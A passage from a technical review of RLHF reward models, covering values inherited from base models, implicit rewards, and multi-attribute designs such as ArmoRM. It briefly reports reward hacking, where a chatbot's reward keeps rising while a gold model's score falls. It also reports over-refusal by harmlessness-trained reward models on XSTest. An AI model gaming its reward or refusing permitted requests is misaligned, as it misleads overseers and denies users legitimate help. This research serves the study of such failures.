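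For GRM-Gemma2-2B, the two- and three-token results resemble the one-token results. "LIFE" and "LOVE" score highest for "greatest thing", and "regret" and "despair" score highest for "worst thing". "Jews" appears in the lowest-scoring answers to both questions, joined to pieces of code. Longer strings that stress how subjective the question is score well on both.

The search also showed that formatting affects the score, which single tokens had not revealed. "LOVE" alone scores 4.56, but it scores 9.05 with the asterisks that mark bold type around it. The highest-scoring long answer contains "authentic Love", but it also contains bold markers and "Cheers friend!", and it isn't grammatical. So value words also appear in high-scoring longer answers, but style also raises the scores. Christian and colleagues describe the search as a proof of concept.

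Even a fair ranking wouldn't predict what a chatbot will say after training. In the standard theory of RLHF, the trained chatbot gives an answer y with probability

P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · e^(β·r(y))

where P₀ is the probability before training, r is the reward and β sets how strongly training follows it. In GRM-Gemma2-2B, "LOVE" and "felicity" differ by only 0.09 points. If a chatbot wrote "LOVE" a thousand times as often as "felicity" before training, with β = 1 it would write it about 1,100 times as often afterwards. Exhaustive search finds what the score would reward, including words that a chatbot would almost never try.

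### Comparing the scores with people's opinions

The EloEverything data come from about 1.8 million choices by 12,515 visitors. Christian and colleagues compared the resulting ranking with the reward models' scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was 0.29, which means a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Agreement was higher among the visitors' 100 favourite items (0.19) than among their 100 least favourite (0.08). Some items had appeared in only six comparisons, so parts of the human ranking are noisy.

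Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the question. The website asks "Which do you rank higher?", and visitors put the universe first and gravity seventh, as if judging importance. The reward models scored answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. Five of the ten gave "Unconditional love" the highest score, and one gave it to "Sports bra". Visitors also ranked "Human sexual activity" 45th, while the models put it at 5,913 on average. The models' tendency to penalize sexual content is a better explanation for that gap than the difference in wording. The visitors are also volunteers, not a representative sample.

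Elle made a more systematic comparison, using American opinion surveys with 493 questions and 60 demographic groups. For each question, Elle scored every answer option and converted the scores into percentages with the softmax function, which divides e^r for each option, where r is its score, by the sum of e^r over all the options. Elle then measured how close these percentages were to each group's actual answers. People with incomes under $30,000 and people whose political party was "Other" were among the best-matched groups. Some religious groups and people with strong political views matched worst. The ranking of the groups was similar for all seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

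This method measures how spread out the scores are as well as which opinions they favour. Suppose four options score 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Softmax gives them between 21% and 29% each, much like an evenly divided group. If the scores were ten times as large, the order would be the same, but the top option would get 64%. A reward model with small gaps between scores will therefore match any group whose members disagree, however the model ranks the options. This may be why groups with firm shared views matched poorly. Elle's comparison needs a baseline that gives every option the same percentage, to show which groups the reward models match better than the baseline does.

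*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared reward model scores for pairs of opposing left-leaning and right-leaning political statements, and found that open reward models scored the left-leaning ones higher on average. The gap was larger in larger models, but these also had different training data.

Telling a reward model whose opinion to represent barely helps. Elle added descriptions of a person to the prompt in three formats, which had only small effects on the match with that person's group (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale). *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether reward models can adapt to value profiles based on the World Values Survey, which covers more than 90 countries, and also reports significant limitations.

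Differences between the people who label the training data affect a reward model's scores. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied two reward models at OpenAI, one trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users and the other on those of experts who knew the company's policies. For each reward model, they used reinforcement learning to write a rubric that would lead a language model to make the same choices. The rubric for the first model rewarded concrete results such as code or lists "even if minor inaccuracies" were present, and favoured accepting the user's premise. The rubric for the expert-trained model gave more weight to accuracy and to following instructions exactly, and favoured keeping refusals under 60 words.

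Unlike one-word rankings, these rubrics describe complete answers, but they are approximate. The ordinary users' rubrics matched their reward model's choices on about 76% of new pairs. The two groups also judged different prompts and answers, which may explain some of the contrast between them. Having both groups label the same pairs would isolate the difference in what they value.

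## What reward models inherit from the language model underneath

Not every difference between reward models comes from the labellers. GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which favoured "LOVE" and "freedom" in the token search, learned from the same preference data. In their 2026 paper, Christian and colleagues looked for the cause in the base models. Their earlier token search had found that the base model accounted for over a quarter of the variance in token ranks.

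They used two word lists that psychologists developed for analysing texts. The first covers agency, the pursuit of individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and communion, relationships with other people (love, family, friendship). The second covers the "moral foundations" of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The ten reward models from the earlier search, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2, scored these words as answers to the 27 positive and 27 negative questions. The researchers then compared the median rank of each group of words.

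### Agency and communion in ten reward models

The table shows which family ranked each group of words higher.

| Words about | As the best thing | As the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama | Gemma |
| Communion | Gemma | Llama |
| Care | Gemma | Llama |
| Authority | Llama | Llama |
| Loyalty | Gemma | Gemma |
| Sanctity | Gemma | Gemma |
| Fairness | Llama | No clear difference |

Only the rows for agency, communion and care reverse when the question is reversed, as they must if the difference is one of values. The first two rows are probably a single finding, because the list has only two groups of words and one can hardly rise unless the other falls.

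The differences in agency and communion are moderate, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the averages are about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If both distributions were bell curves, they would overlap a lot, and a random value from the higher one would exceed a random value from the lower one about 61% of the time.

Llama-based models "prefer agency" only in comparison with Gemma-based ones. Both families have more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens. The Gemma-based models average five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

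Comparing ten public models can't isolate the effect of the base model, because the models also differ in size and training. Three of the four Gemma-based models have 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based models has more than 8 billion. The models come from five developers, who used different data and training methods.

### The same split in the language models

If the base models are the source, the split should exist before anybody trains a reward model. Christian and colleagues ranked 82 nouns by the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B each assigned to them as answers. On positive questions, Llama ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, and the pattern reversed on negative questions. They found the same pattern in the pretrained-only versions, so in these two models the split predates their chatbot training. Their statistical test treats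 the 54 questions as the sample, so it shows that the pattern doesn't depend on the wording, but it can't show that other Gemma and Llama models share it.

To compare more models, the researchers turned the standard theory of RLHF around. They took its formula for the trained chatbot, P(y) ∝ P₀(y) · e^(β·r(y)), and solved it for the reward:

r(y) = (1/β) · log(P(y) / P₀(y)) + constant

The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The formula works for almost any two language models, even if neither was trained from the other. With Gemma as P₀ and Llama as P, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Researchers call this an implicit reward and can rank every token by it, as they would with a real reward model.

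In practice, the raw log-ratio produces nonsense, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply it by the average of the two probabilities:

weighted score = ½ (P + P₀) · log(P / P₀)

Here is an example with invented probabilities:

| Answer | P₀ (Gemma) | P (Llama) | Log-ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.01 | 0.40 | 3.69 | 0.76 |
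| Love | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.10 | −0.44 |
| setText | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁹ | 11.51 | 0.000000006 |

The log-ratio alone would rank the piece of code as the answer Llama favours most. The weighting removes it, because writing something once in a billion answers is not noticeably different from never writing it.

The researchers tested the weighting by training a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and comparing it with the original. Of the eight scores they tried for measuring the difference, the weighted score and one other best recovered the ten words. They chose the weighted score because swapping the two models only flips its sign. However, the test favoured this kind of measure because the altered model assigned nearly all of its probability to those ten words. The score might not detect a subtler shift in values spread over many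 unlikely words.

Christian and colleagues then compared Llama 3 chatbots of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma 2 chatbots of 2 to 27 billion on the question about the greatest thing ever. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, meaning Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". "Love" was one of the two lowest-scoring tokens in every pairing, and "Freedom" was among the highest in 17. The split therefore isn't limited to the two small models.

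The rest of the ranking fits the contrast between agency and communion less well. In the comparison of Llama 3.2 3B with Gemma 2 2B, the lowest token is the pair of asterisks that marks bold type, rather than "Love". The second-highest is "That", which probably begins a sentence. "Friend", in sixth place on Llama's side, is a communion word, and "Har", in seventh, is another if it begins "Harmony". The weighted score reflects any difference in how the two models tend to start their answers, and the contrast between agency and communion depends heavily on two very common answers.

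The gap between "Freedom" and "Love" also grew with model size, which the paper presents as a sign that the effect is robust. When Llama 3.2 3B is compared with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, the score for "Freedom" rises from 0.50 to 0.83 to 1.29. Because the Llama model is the same each time, the rise must come from larger Gemma models giving "Freedom" less probability. But larger models may simply be more certain of their usual answer, which would produce the same rise even if their values had not shifted further toward love.

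### Two base models, one dataset

The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the chatbot versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used identical data and settings for both. One pair of models learned from about 77,000 Skywork preference pairs, and the others learned from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, Unified Feedback. During the Skywork runs, they saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and used it to score the whole vocabulary on the "greatest thing" question.

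The gap between the two models was widest in the first saved copy, narrowed until about the fourth, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for agency words like "choice" and fell for communion words like "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model's scores rose for "marriages" and "families" and fell for "accuracy" and "decision". So the preference data do bear somewhat on agency and communion, and they moved both models towards a middle position that neither reached.

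The plateau looks less surprising given how much of the data the models had already seen. Each step used 16 pairs, so by step 4,000 they had seen 64,000 of the 77,000 pairs. They finished the first pass about 800 steps later and spent the rest of the training repeating pairs. The plateau therefore shows that repeating the same data doesn't close the gap, but gives little evidence about what new data would do. The runs on Unified Feedback suggest that new data help, since the gap shrank as the number of pairs grew. The researchers estimate that removing most of the gap takes roughly 100,000 pairs or more.

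That estimate applies to two small models and one contrast between values. Each setting had a single run, so chance could explain part of the difference between dataset sizes. The training also used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns small additions to them. Ordinary training can move a model further from its starting point, so it might remove more of the gap.

The reward model built on a third base model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one. Its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow during training on the Skywork pairs and may have widened, and its gaps with both other models remained after training on 106,000 pairs. However, its highest-scoring tokens at the end of the Skywork run were "Create", "Learning", "help", "Creators" and "ERCHANTABILITY", a fragment of a word common in software licences. Hardly any of these concern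 relationships. The lean towards communion is measured by the median rank of a long list of words, so a model can show it even when its highest-scoring tokens are about something else.

Chatbots change in a similar way during training. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) estimates how models weigh honesty against kindness, for example when somebody asks for an opinion on a bad cake. Chatbots built on Llama and Qwen changed most in the first quarter of preference training, and training on the same feedback didn't make their overall profiles converge. However, when ArmoRM supplied the rewards, the measure of how much a speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind moved to about 0.7 for both chatbots on both datasets. With DPO, which uses no separate reward model, Qwen's value stayed close to 1. A shared reward model may therefore pull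 different chatbots towards its own balance between informativeness and kindness, and so pass on any leaning it has inherited.

### Reward models that keep their language ability

The two models in the opening example, GRM-Gemma2-2B and GRM-Llama3.2-3B, come from a method designed to preserve what the base model has learned. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, start from the problem that a new reward head has random weights. Training the network through such a head can distort hidden states that were useful before. Their method, the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), keeps the original output layer next to the reward head and trains both:

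L = (1 − α) · L_reward + α · L_text

L_reward is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In the simplest version, L_text is low when the output layer still gives the preferred answer a high probability. The weight α sets how strongly training preserves the model's ability to write text.

This made reward models more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. For a two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 preference pairs, accuracy on new pairs from the same collection rose from 68.8% to 71.5%. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, it rose from 70.3% to 78.7%. A classifier on a frozen network reached 68.6% on that test, so ordinary training added less than two points to what the base model already provided.

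Christian and colleagues found a large gap between how the Gemma-based and Llama-based GRMs rank agency and communion words, even though these models had been trained on more than 630,000 preference pairs. In their own runs, training on about a sixth as many pairs had removed most of the gap. They suggest that protecting the hidden states also protects the inherited values.

This explanation is plausible but untested, because the GRMs also differ from the other models in their data and training procedure. Training the same base models on the same pairs with α = 0 and with α above zero would test it. If it is right, developers face a trade-off, because the same hidden states would carry both the base model's leanings and the knowledge that helps a reward model judge unfamiliar answers.

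### What the preference data leave to the base model

Inherited values could persist because preference data rarely concern them. *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant et al., 2024) assigned one main value to each of 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom or knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for only 3%. But these labels describe what each text is about, and a reward model learns from the difference between two answers. It learns nothing about justice from a conversation on that subject if both answers take the same position.

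Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, compared chosen and rejected answers on topics such as immigration and abortion, classifying each as supporting, opposing or neutral. In HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, two common preference datasets, the chosen and rejected answers differed mostly in length, tone and style, and little in position. Training on these datasets usually changed a chatbot's positions little, though one algorithm raised support for action on climate change by as much as 27 percentage points. Preference training can change values when the pairs differ in values. When the researchers wrote pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it, DPO raised one chatbot's support for immigration by 53 points.

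Public data cover many values to some extent. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched six preference datasets for pairs that clearly differ on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude models should behave. They needed 4,000 pairs per value, with no pair used twice. They found enough for 49 values and dropped the other 17.

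A lack of relevant preference pairs affects a reward model differently from an even split of opinion. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B to lean towards the survey answers of Democrats or Republicans. They then trained these models further with DPO on evenly balanced pairs, which left the earlier leaning almost intact. To remove an extreme leaning, they needed a clear majority of pairs from the other side.

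DPO's implicit reward measures the chatbot's change from its starting model. On balanced pairs, the DPO loss is lowest when this reward favours neither answer, so the chatbot keeps the leaning it started with. A separate reward model's scores are not measured relative to a starting model. Its loss on balanced pairs is lowest when both answers get the same score, so enough balanced data would erase an inherited leaning. I therefore expect inherited leanings to be strongest on questions the pairs don't cover.

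Even safety judgments can come largely from the base model. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on HelpSteer2, whose ratings cover qualities such as correctness and verbosity. The reward model built on the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B scored 64.7 on the safety part of RewardBench, while the one built on the chatbot version scored 84.6. Most of that gap must come from what the chatbot had learned beforehand, since the preference data were the same. Reward models therefore inherit from later stages of the base model's training as well as from pretraining.

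Developers normally choose a base model for accuracy. Ahrabian and colleagues report that about half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 were built on Llama 3 models, and that switching to the best alternative of similar size improved scores by 3% to 14%. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 were the alternatives that improved scores consistently, and they are the two families that lean towards communion in Christian and colleagues' tests. A developer who switched for accuracy could shift the reward model's values without noticing, because RewardBench doesn't measure values.

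A chatbot trained against a reward model also inherits leanings from its own base model. RLHF usually penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting point, P₀, so a chatbot built on Gemma and trained against a Llama-based reward model would mix the leanings of both families. Loosening the penalty would weaken Gemma's influence and strengthen Llama's.

### How a leaning might reach the score

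Nobody has yet shown how the inheritance works inside the network. One possibility is that the hidden states encode how well an answer fits the question, according to the base model. People tend to prefer answers that fit, so training would align the reward direction with fit, and "love" would score well in a Gemma-based model simply because it is a likely reply for Gemma. Another possibility is that the network represents communion separately and the score depends on that representation.

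Liu, Bhatia and colleagues offer some support for the idea that a base model's internal activity shapes how training on one value affects others. They trained language models on one value at a time and measured how the models' behaviour changed on the other values (the spillover). For each value, they also computed a direction from the base model's hidden states on answers that followed the value and answers that violated it. The similarity between two values' directions correlated with the spillover at up to about 0.45, compared with 0.05 for the similarity between the values' written descriptions. Preference data on one subject could therefore change a reward model's scores on another, in a pattern that depends on the base model. But the study used language models that write text, not reward models, and a correlation doesn't show that the directions cause the spillover.

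The two explanations make different predictions about individual words. Christian and colleagues compared the median ranks of whole groups, which can't distinguish them. If the score tracks aptness, communion words to which Gemma assigns higher probability should get higher rewards than other communion words. If the score depends on communion as such, even unlikely communion words should score higher in the Gemma-based model than in the Llama-based one. Activation patching could test the first explanation directly. The base model computes the probability of "love" at the last token of the prompt, but the reward head reads a later token. If the first explanation is right, some attention block would have to carry the information forward, and replacing that block's output should change the reward.

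## Reward models with separate scores for separate qualities

Developers can't tell from a single score which quality raised it. Some therefore put several heads on one network and train each to score a different quality, such as correctness or safety. The heads have names that people understand, so these models look like the easiest place to find represented values. How much the names indicate about those values depends on how developers fit the heads and who rated the answers.

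### Regression on rated attributes

NVIDIA built its early multi-attribute reward models on HelpSteer, which also supplied labels for MRMBench, and on its successor. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, collected ratings of 21,362 answers to 10,681 prompts. People rated each answer on the same five qualities as in HelpSteer, again from 0 to 4. The reward model turns the last hidden state h into five scores,

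r_i = w_i · h + b_i

and training minimises the total squared error, Σ (r_i − y_i)², where y_i is the rating for attribute i. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, this loss would change if every answer to a prompt gained 10 points. The scores therefore have a fixed zero point, and developers can compare them across prompts as long as the raters applied the same standard to each.

Ranking answers requires a single number. For the version built on Llama 3 70B, the sum was

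R = 0.65 helpfulness + 0.8 correctness + 0.45 coherence + 0.55 complexity − 0.4 verbosity

Wang, Dong and colleagues chose the weights that gave the highest score on RewardBench, so the model's 88.8% accuracy there partly reflects tuning to the test. The same is true of the larger Nemotron-4 340B version, which led the benchmark in June 2024 with 92.0%. They used a different weighted sum to train chatbots, leaving out complexity and verbosity.

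The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) says this design separates real helpfulness from mere length better than training on preference pairs does. The reasoning is that a model which has to predict verbosity can tell it apart from quality. But adding a verbosity head can improve the helpfulness score only by changing the network that produces the hidden states. If those states are fixed, the loss is a sum of five separate terms, and the best weights for helpfulness are the same with or without the verbosity head.

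A simpler explanation is that helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2 barely rise with length. Data quality also matters a great deal. The same design scored only 66.1 when trained on the original HelpSteer, which had weaker answers and one rater for each. HelpSteer2 had at least three raters per answer, and its makers discarded about half of all ratings.

In NVIDIA's later *RLBFF* (2025), users can choose a principle when they run the reward model, instead of relying on fixed attributes. The model then judges, yes or no, whether a response satisfies that principle.

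### How ArmoRM combines 19 scores

Adding up attributes with fixed weights treats a maths problem and a request for a weapon alike. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, designed ArmoRM to set the weights from the prompt. They built it as follows:

1. They took an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model built on Llama 3 8B and froze its network.
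2. They fitted 19 attribute heads to its last hidden states by linear regression, using about 585,000 rated answers from eight datasets. They rescaled all ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer counts only towards the attributes for which it has a rating.
3. They corrected each score for verbosity.
4. They trained a small network, the gate, to weight the scores.

The correction subtracts a multiple of the verbosity score v:

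r′_i = r_i − λ_i · v

Wang, Xiong and colleagues chose the multiple λ_i so that r′_i and v have zero Spearman rank correlation across UltraFeedback, a large dataset of answers rated by GPT-4. With the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, λ_i would be Cov(r_i, v) / Var(v), the slope of a regression line, but there is no such formula for the Spearman correlation.

The gate reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and outputs 19 weights g_i, which are never negative and add up to 1. The final score is

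R = Σ g_i · r′_i

The gate learns from about a million preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, while everything else stays frozen.

Suppose helpfulness and safety are the only attributes besides verbosity. One user asks, for a chemistry class, why bleach and vinegar produce chlorine gas. Another asks how to fill a room with the gas. Each prompt has two candidate answers, one that explains the reaction in detail and one that only warns against mixing the chemicals. For simplicity, assume the attribute scores are the same for both prompts, and that λ is 0.25 for helpfulness and 0 for safety.

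| | Detailed answer | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Verbosity | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Corrected helpfulness | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Safety | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Final score, chemistry class (weights 0.8 and 0.2) | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Final score, filling a room (weights 0.2 and 0.8) | 0.46 | 0.80 |

The weights in brackets are for helpfulness and safety. The detailed answer scores higher whenever the weight on safety is below 0.375. In the real model, the attribute scores would also differ between the prompts, because the final hidden state contains information about both the prompt and the answer.

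For any one prompt the weights are fixed, so the reward has a single direction, Σ g_i (w_i − λ_i w_v), where w_v is the direction of the verbosity head. ArmoRM is therefore a linear reward model whose direction changes from prompt to prompt. Nadaf's measurements used the unweighted average of the 19 directions, which the model may never use.

The verbosity correction also holds only on average over one dataset. Even if no corrected score favours wordy answers by itself, a mixture of the scores can still favour them when its weights vary with the prompt. The correction lowers the score of a detailed answer even when the user needs the detail.

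### What the frozen network already contained

Wang, Xiong and colleagues call the second step linear probing. The network stays frozen, so training on the ratings can't add to what it represents about safety or honesty. Each head is fitted to the direction in the existing hidden states that best predicts one kind of rating. ArmoRM's scores therefore reflect information that could already be read from an ordinary preference-trained model, and they have the same weaknesses as any other probe.

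Because the network is frozen, ArmoRM and the original reward model compute identical hidden states, which allows an unusually clean comparison. The table shows their accuracy on RewardBench. The overall figure also includes, at half weight, a fifth category that the table leaves out.

| | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 99.4 | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.4 | 83.6 |
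| ArmoRM | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 89.0 |

The hidden states must already have contained the information that produced the gains in reasoning and hard chat, but the original reward head did not use it. This is good evidence that a reward model can encode more about quality than its score reflects.

The comparison doesn't show that the named attributes produced the gains. ArmoRM's heads and gate also learned from a lot of extra data, including checked steps of mathematical reasoning. Wang, Xiong and colleagues didn't test a single new head trained on the same million pairs, which might have done as well. They also didn't test a gate over 19 random directions, which might have done as well too, given how well random directions worked in SparseRM.

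### Training the heads and the network together

If the network isn't frozen, attribute ratings can change what it represents. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, trained a model called SMORM with one preference head and several attribute heads on the same hidden states. Its loss adds the two kinds of training:

L = −log σ(w_S · (h_chosen − h_rejected)) + Σ (w_i · h − y_i)²

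Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and w_S is the direction of the preference head. The first term uses preference pairs and the second uses rated answers, which can come from a different dataset. After training, a developer can score answers with the preference head, the average of the attribute heads, or both.

To test for reward hacking, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained chatbots against reward models built on Gemma 2B and scored the results with a larger "gold" reward model. With an ordinary reward model, the chatbot's reward kept rising while its gold score rose slowly and then fell. With GRM, the method that preserves a model's language ability, the gold score rose quickly before it fell, and with SMORM it rose throughout. SMORM also did best on prompts from a different dataset than the preference pairs it was trained on, and in best-of-n sampling with up to 405 answers. When the reward models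 were built on the larger Mistral 7B, the ordinary one led to no clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, though SMORM still did better.

The preference head alone worked about as well as all the heads together, so the benefit seems to come from how training on the ratings changes the hidden states, rather than from using several scores afterwards. But the gold model is also a learned reward model, so the test would miss any flaw it shares with SMORM.

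Joint training also raised average accuracy on RewardBench. These results are for models trained on 40,000 preference pairs, HelpSteer2's ratings, or both.

| Score used | Base model | Trained alone | Trained jointly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference head | Gemma 2B | 64.2 | 71.0 |
| Average of attribute heads | Gemma 2B | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Average of attribute heads | Mistral 7B | 66.0 | 79.9 |

With a gate like ArmoRM's, the Mistral version scored 89.0, just above NVIDIA's model, which scored 88.8 and has ten times as many parameters. A version built on Llama 3.1 8B matched ArmoRM's score of 90.4 using about a sixteenth of the data.

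The gains for the attribute heads don't show that the coherence head became better at judging coherence. RewardBench tests only whether the heads' average score is higher for the preferred answer. A plain average also counts verbosity as a merit, whereas NVIDIA's weights counted it as a fault. Preference training may have made all the heads' scores reflect general preference more closely. Comparing each head's scores with new human ratings of the same attribute would settle this.

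*Pragma-VL* (2026) applies joint training to models that handle images as well as text. Its reward model weights helpfulness against safety according to the query. The paper's method trains the separate scores and the combined score together, whereas ArmoRM freezes the attribute heads first.

### What an attribute's name guarantees

An attribute head learns to predict ratings, so the meaning of its score depends on the instructions the raters followed. In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 rate answers on four qualities. The table includes two of these and three from HelpSteer2.

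| Attribute | Rater | Scale | What the rating covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (HelpSteer2) | People in the US | 0–4 | Overall quality |
| Correctness (HelpSteer2) | People in the US | 0–4 | Accuracy and completeness |
| Verbosity (HelpSteer2) | People in the US | 0–4 | Wordiness, given what the prompt calls for |
| Truthfulness (UltraFeedback) | GPT-4 | 1–5 | Agreement with facts and the prompt |
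| Honesty (UltraFeedback) | GPT-4 | 1–5 | Whether stated uncertainty matches accuracy |

The helpfulness score in HelpSteer2 summarizes the other qualities rather than measuring a separate one. In one example from the guidelines, the prompt asks whether a paragraph about a pop song contains religious comments, yes or no. The answer "No" gets 4 for helpfulness, and a full sentence with the same content gets 3, although both get 4 for correctness. Verbosity isn't the same as length, because two answers of equal length can get different verbosity ratings if their prompts call for different amounts of detail. ArmoRM's correction uses the verbosity ratings from the original HelpSteer, so it targets how wordy people found the answers.

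Raters also agree more about some attributes than others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, HelpSteer2's raters reached 0.79 for helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence and complexity. Even the higher figures overstate how much the raters agreed, because Wang, Dong and colleagues kept only the three most similar ratings of each answer and removed pairs with large disagreements about helpfulness.

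A reward model can also favour a quality that none of its scores is named after. HelpSteer2's raters marked answers as safe or unsafe, and a single curse word was enough to make an answer unsafe. The reward model has no separate score for safety, yet its 70-billion-parameter version got 92.8 on the safety part of RewardBench, so it favours safe answers.

Language models produced at least ten of the 19 kinds of rating used to train ArmoRM, and five of those come from UltraFeedback. In an example from Cui and colleagues, a user asks when to take vitamin D supplements, and GPT-4 rates four answers only on how well they follow the instruction. The two longest answers get 5. The others get 4 and 3 because they lack detail, which the user never asked for. A head trained on such ratings to score instruction-following would learn to reward thoroughness.

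### Whether an honesty score measures honesty

UltraFeedback's honesty rating is meant to measure whether the confidence expressed in an answer fits its accuracy, not whether the answer is true or sincere. GPT-4 judges honesty this way because it can't see what the chatbot that wrote the answer "believes". A wrong answer that admits doubt therefore counts as honest, as does a confident right answer, while a right answer that hedges falls short and a confident wrong answer is dishonest.

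A linear head can't compute this from accuracy and confidence alone. Suppose the hidden state has one entry for whether the answer is right and one for whether it is confident, each 0 or 1. With weights a and b and a constant c, the head gives these scores:

| Answer | Honest by the definition? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right and confident | Yes | a + b + c |
| Wrong and hedged | Yes | c |
| Right and hedged | No | a + c |
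| Wrong and confident | No | b + c |

The scores of the two honest answers add up to a + b + 2c, and so do the scores of the other two, so no choice of weights can give the honest answers a higher average score. ArmoRM's honesty head can therefore measure honesty only if the frozen network already computes whether confidence and accuracy match. If it doesn't, the head has to rely on something simpler that tends to accompany high ratings, such as accuracy or tone.

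The honesty head may well be responding to tone. To vary the answers, Cui and colleagues instructed some of the chatbots to be honest by using words like "I guess" and "perhaps". The chat versions of Llama 2, which have a recognisably careful style, also earned higher honesty ratings, which Cui and colleagues attribute to RLHF training. Scoring all four kinds of answer to the same questions would show what the head responds to.

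### When the scores pull apart

Separate scores are only useful if they sometimes disagree. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) studied such disagreements with 54 small reward models trained on the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, the harmlessness half, or both. For one request involving an email, the harmlessness models prefer a refusal because they treat the request as a breach of privacy, while the others prefer the informative answer.

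Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives interfere, because models trained on both often do worse than the specialised models. Their results on XSTest, which checks whether models refuse only when they should, suggest a more favourable interpretation. The last column is the average of the other two.

| Trained on | Should refuse | Should answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 98.7 | 5.8 | 52.2 |
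| Helpfulness | 11.5 | 91.4 | 51.4 |
| Both | 86.1 | 63.9 | 75.0 |

Each specialised model either nearly always prefers refusing or nearly always prefers answering, so it does well on the prompts where that is the right response. Only the models trained on both qualities can distinguish prompts that should be refused from prompts that should be answered.

The evidence for conflict inside the network is more persuasive, though limited. Tanwar and Atanasova picked out the 10% of neurons (single units of the network) that were most active for each objective. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets. In the models trained on both objectives, switching off the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on safety tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while switching off the rest of either set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

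They then copied the shared neurons' activity from each specialised model into the combined one and compared how the two copies changed its accuracy. On a scale from −1 (always in opposite directions) to 1 (always in the same direction), the shared neurons scored −0.50 on safety tasks, compared with 0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks they scored −0.04, which is no clear pattern. The models were versions of GPT-2 and SmolLM2, and larger networks may have more capacity to represent the objectives separately.

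Conflicts also arise when a chatbot trains on several scores at once. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, show that, for a small training step of size η, the average of score m changes by about

η · Cov(r_m, R)

where the covariance is over the answers that the chatbot currently writes. An attribute gets worse if the answers that score well on it tend to have a low combined score.

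In the chlorine example, suppose the chatbot gives each answer half the time to the user who wants to fill a room with gas. The detailed answer's corrected helpfulness is 0.3 higher than the other answer's, but its final score is 0.34 lower. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 × (−0.34), or about −0.026, so training makes the chatbot less helpful on this prompt, as it should.

The same rule can lower a quality that developers want to preserve. Lu and Jiang trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to solve maths problems accurately, concisely and clearly. With nearly every method of combining the three scores, the answers became shorter and clearer, but accuracy fell from its peak. With Qwen3-1.7B, most of the same methods improved all three qualities. So whether two qualities conflict depends on the chatbot as well as the reward model. Shen, Xia and colleagues report limited interference between objectives when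 they gave a chatbot a separate output layer for each one (*Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards*, 2026).

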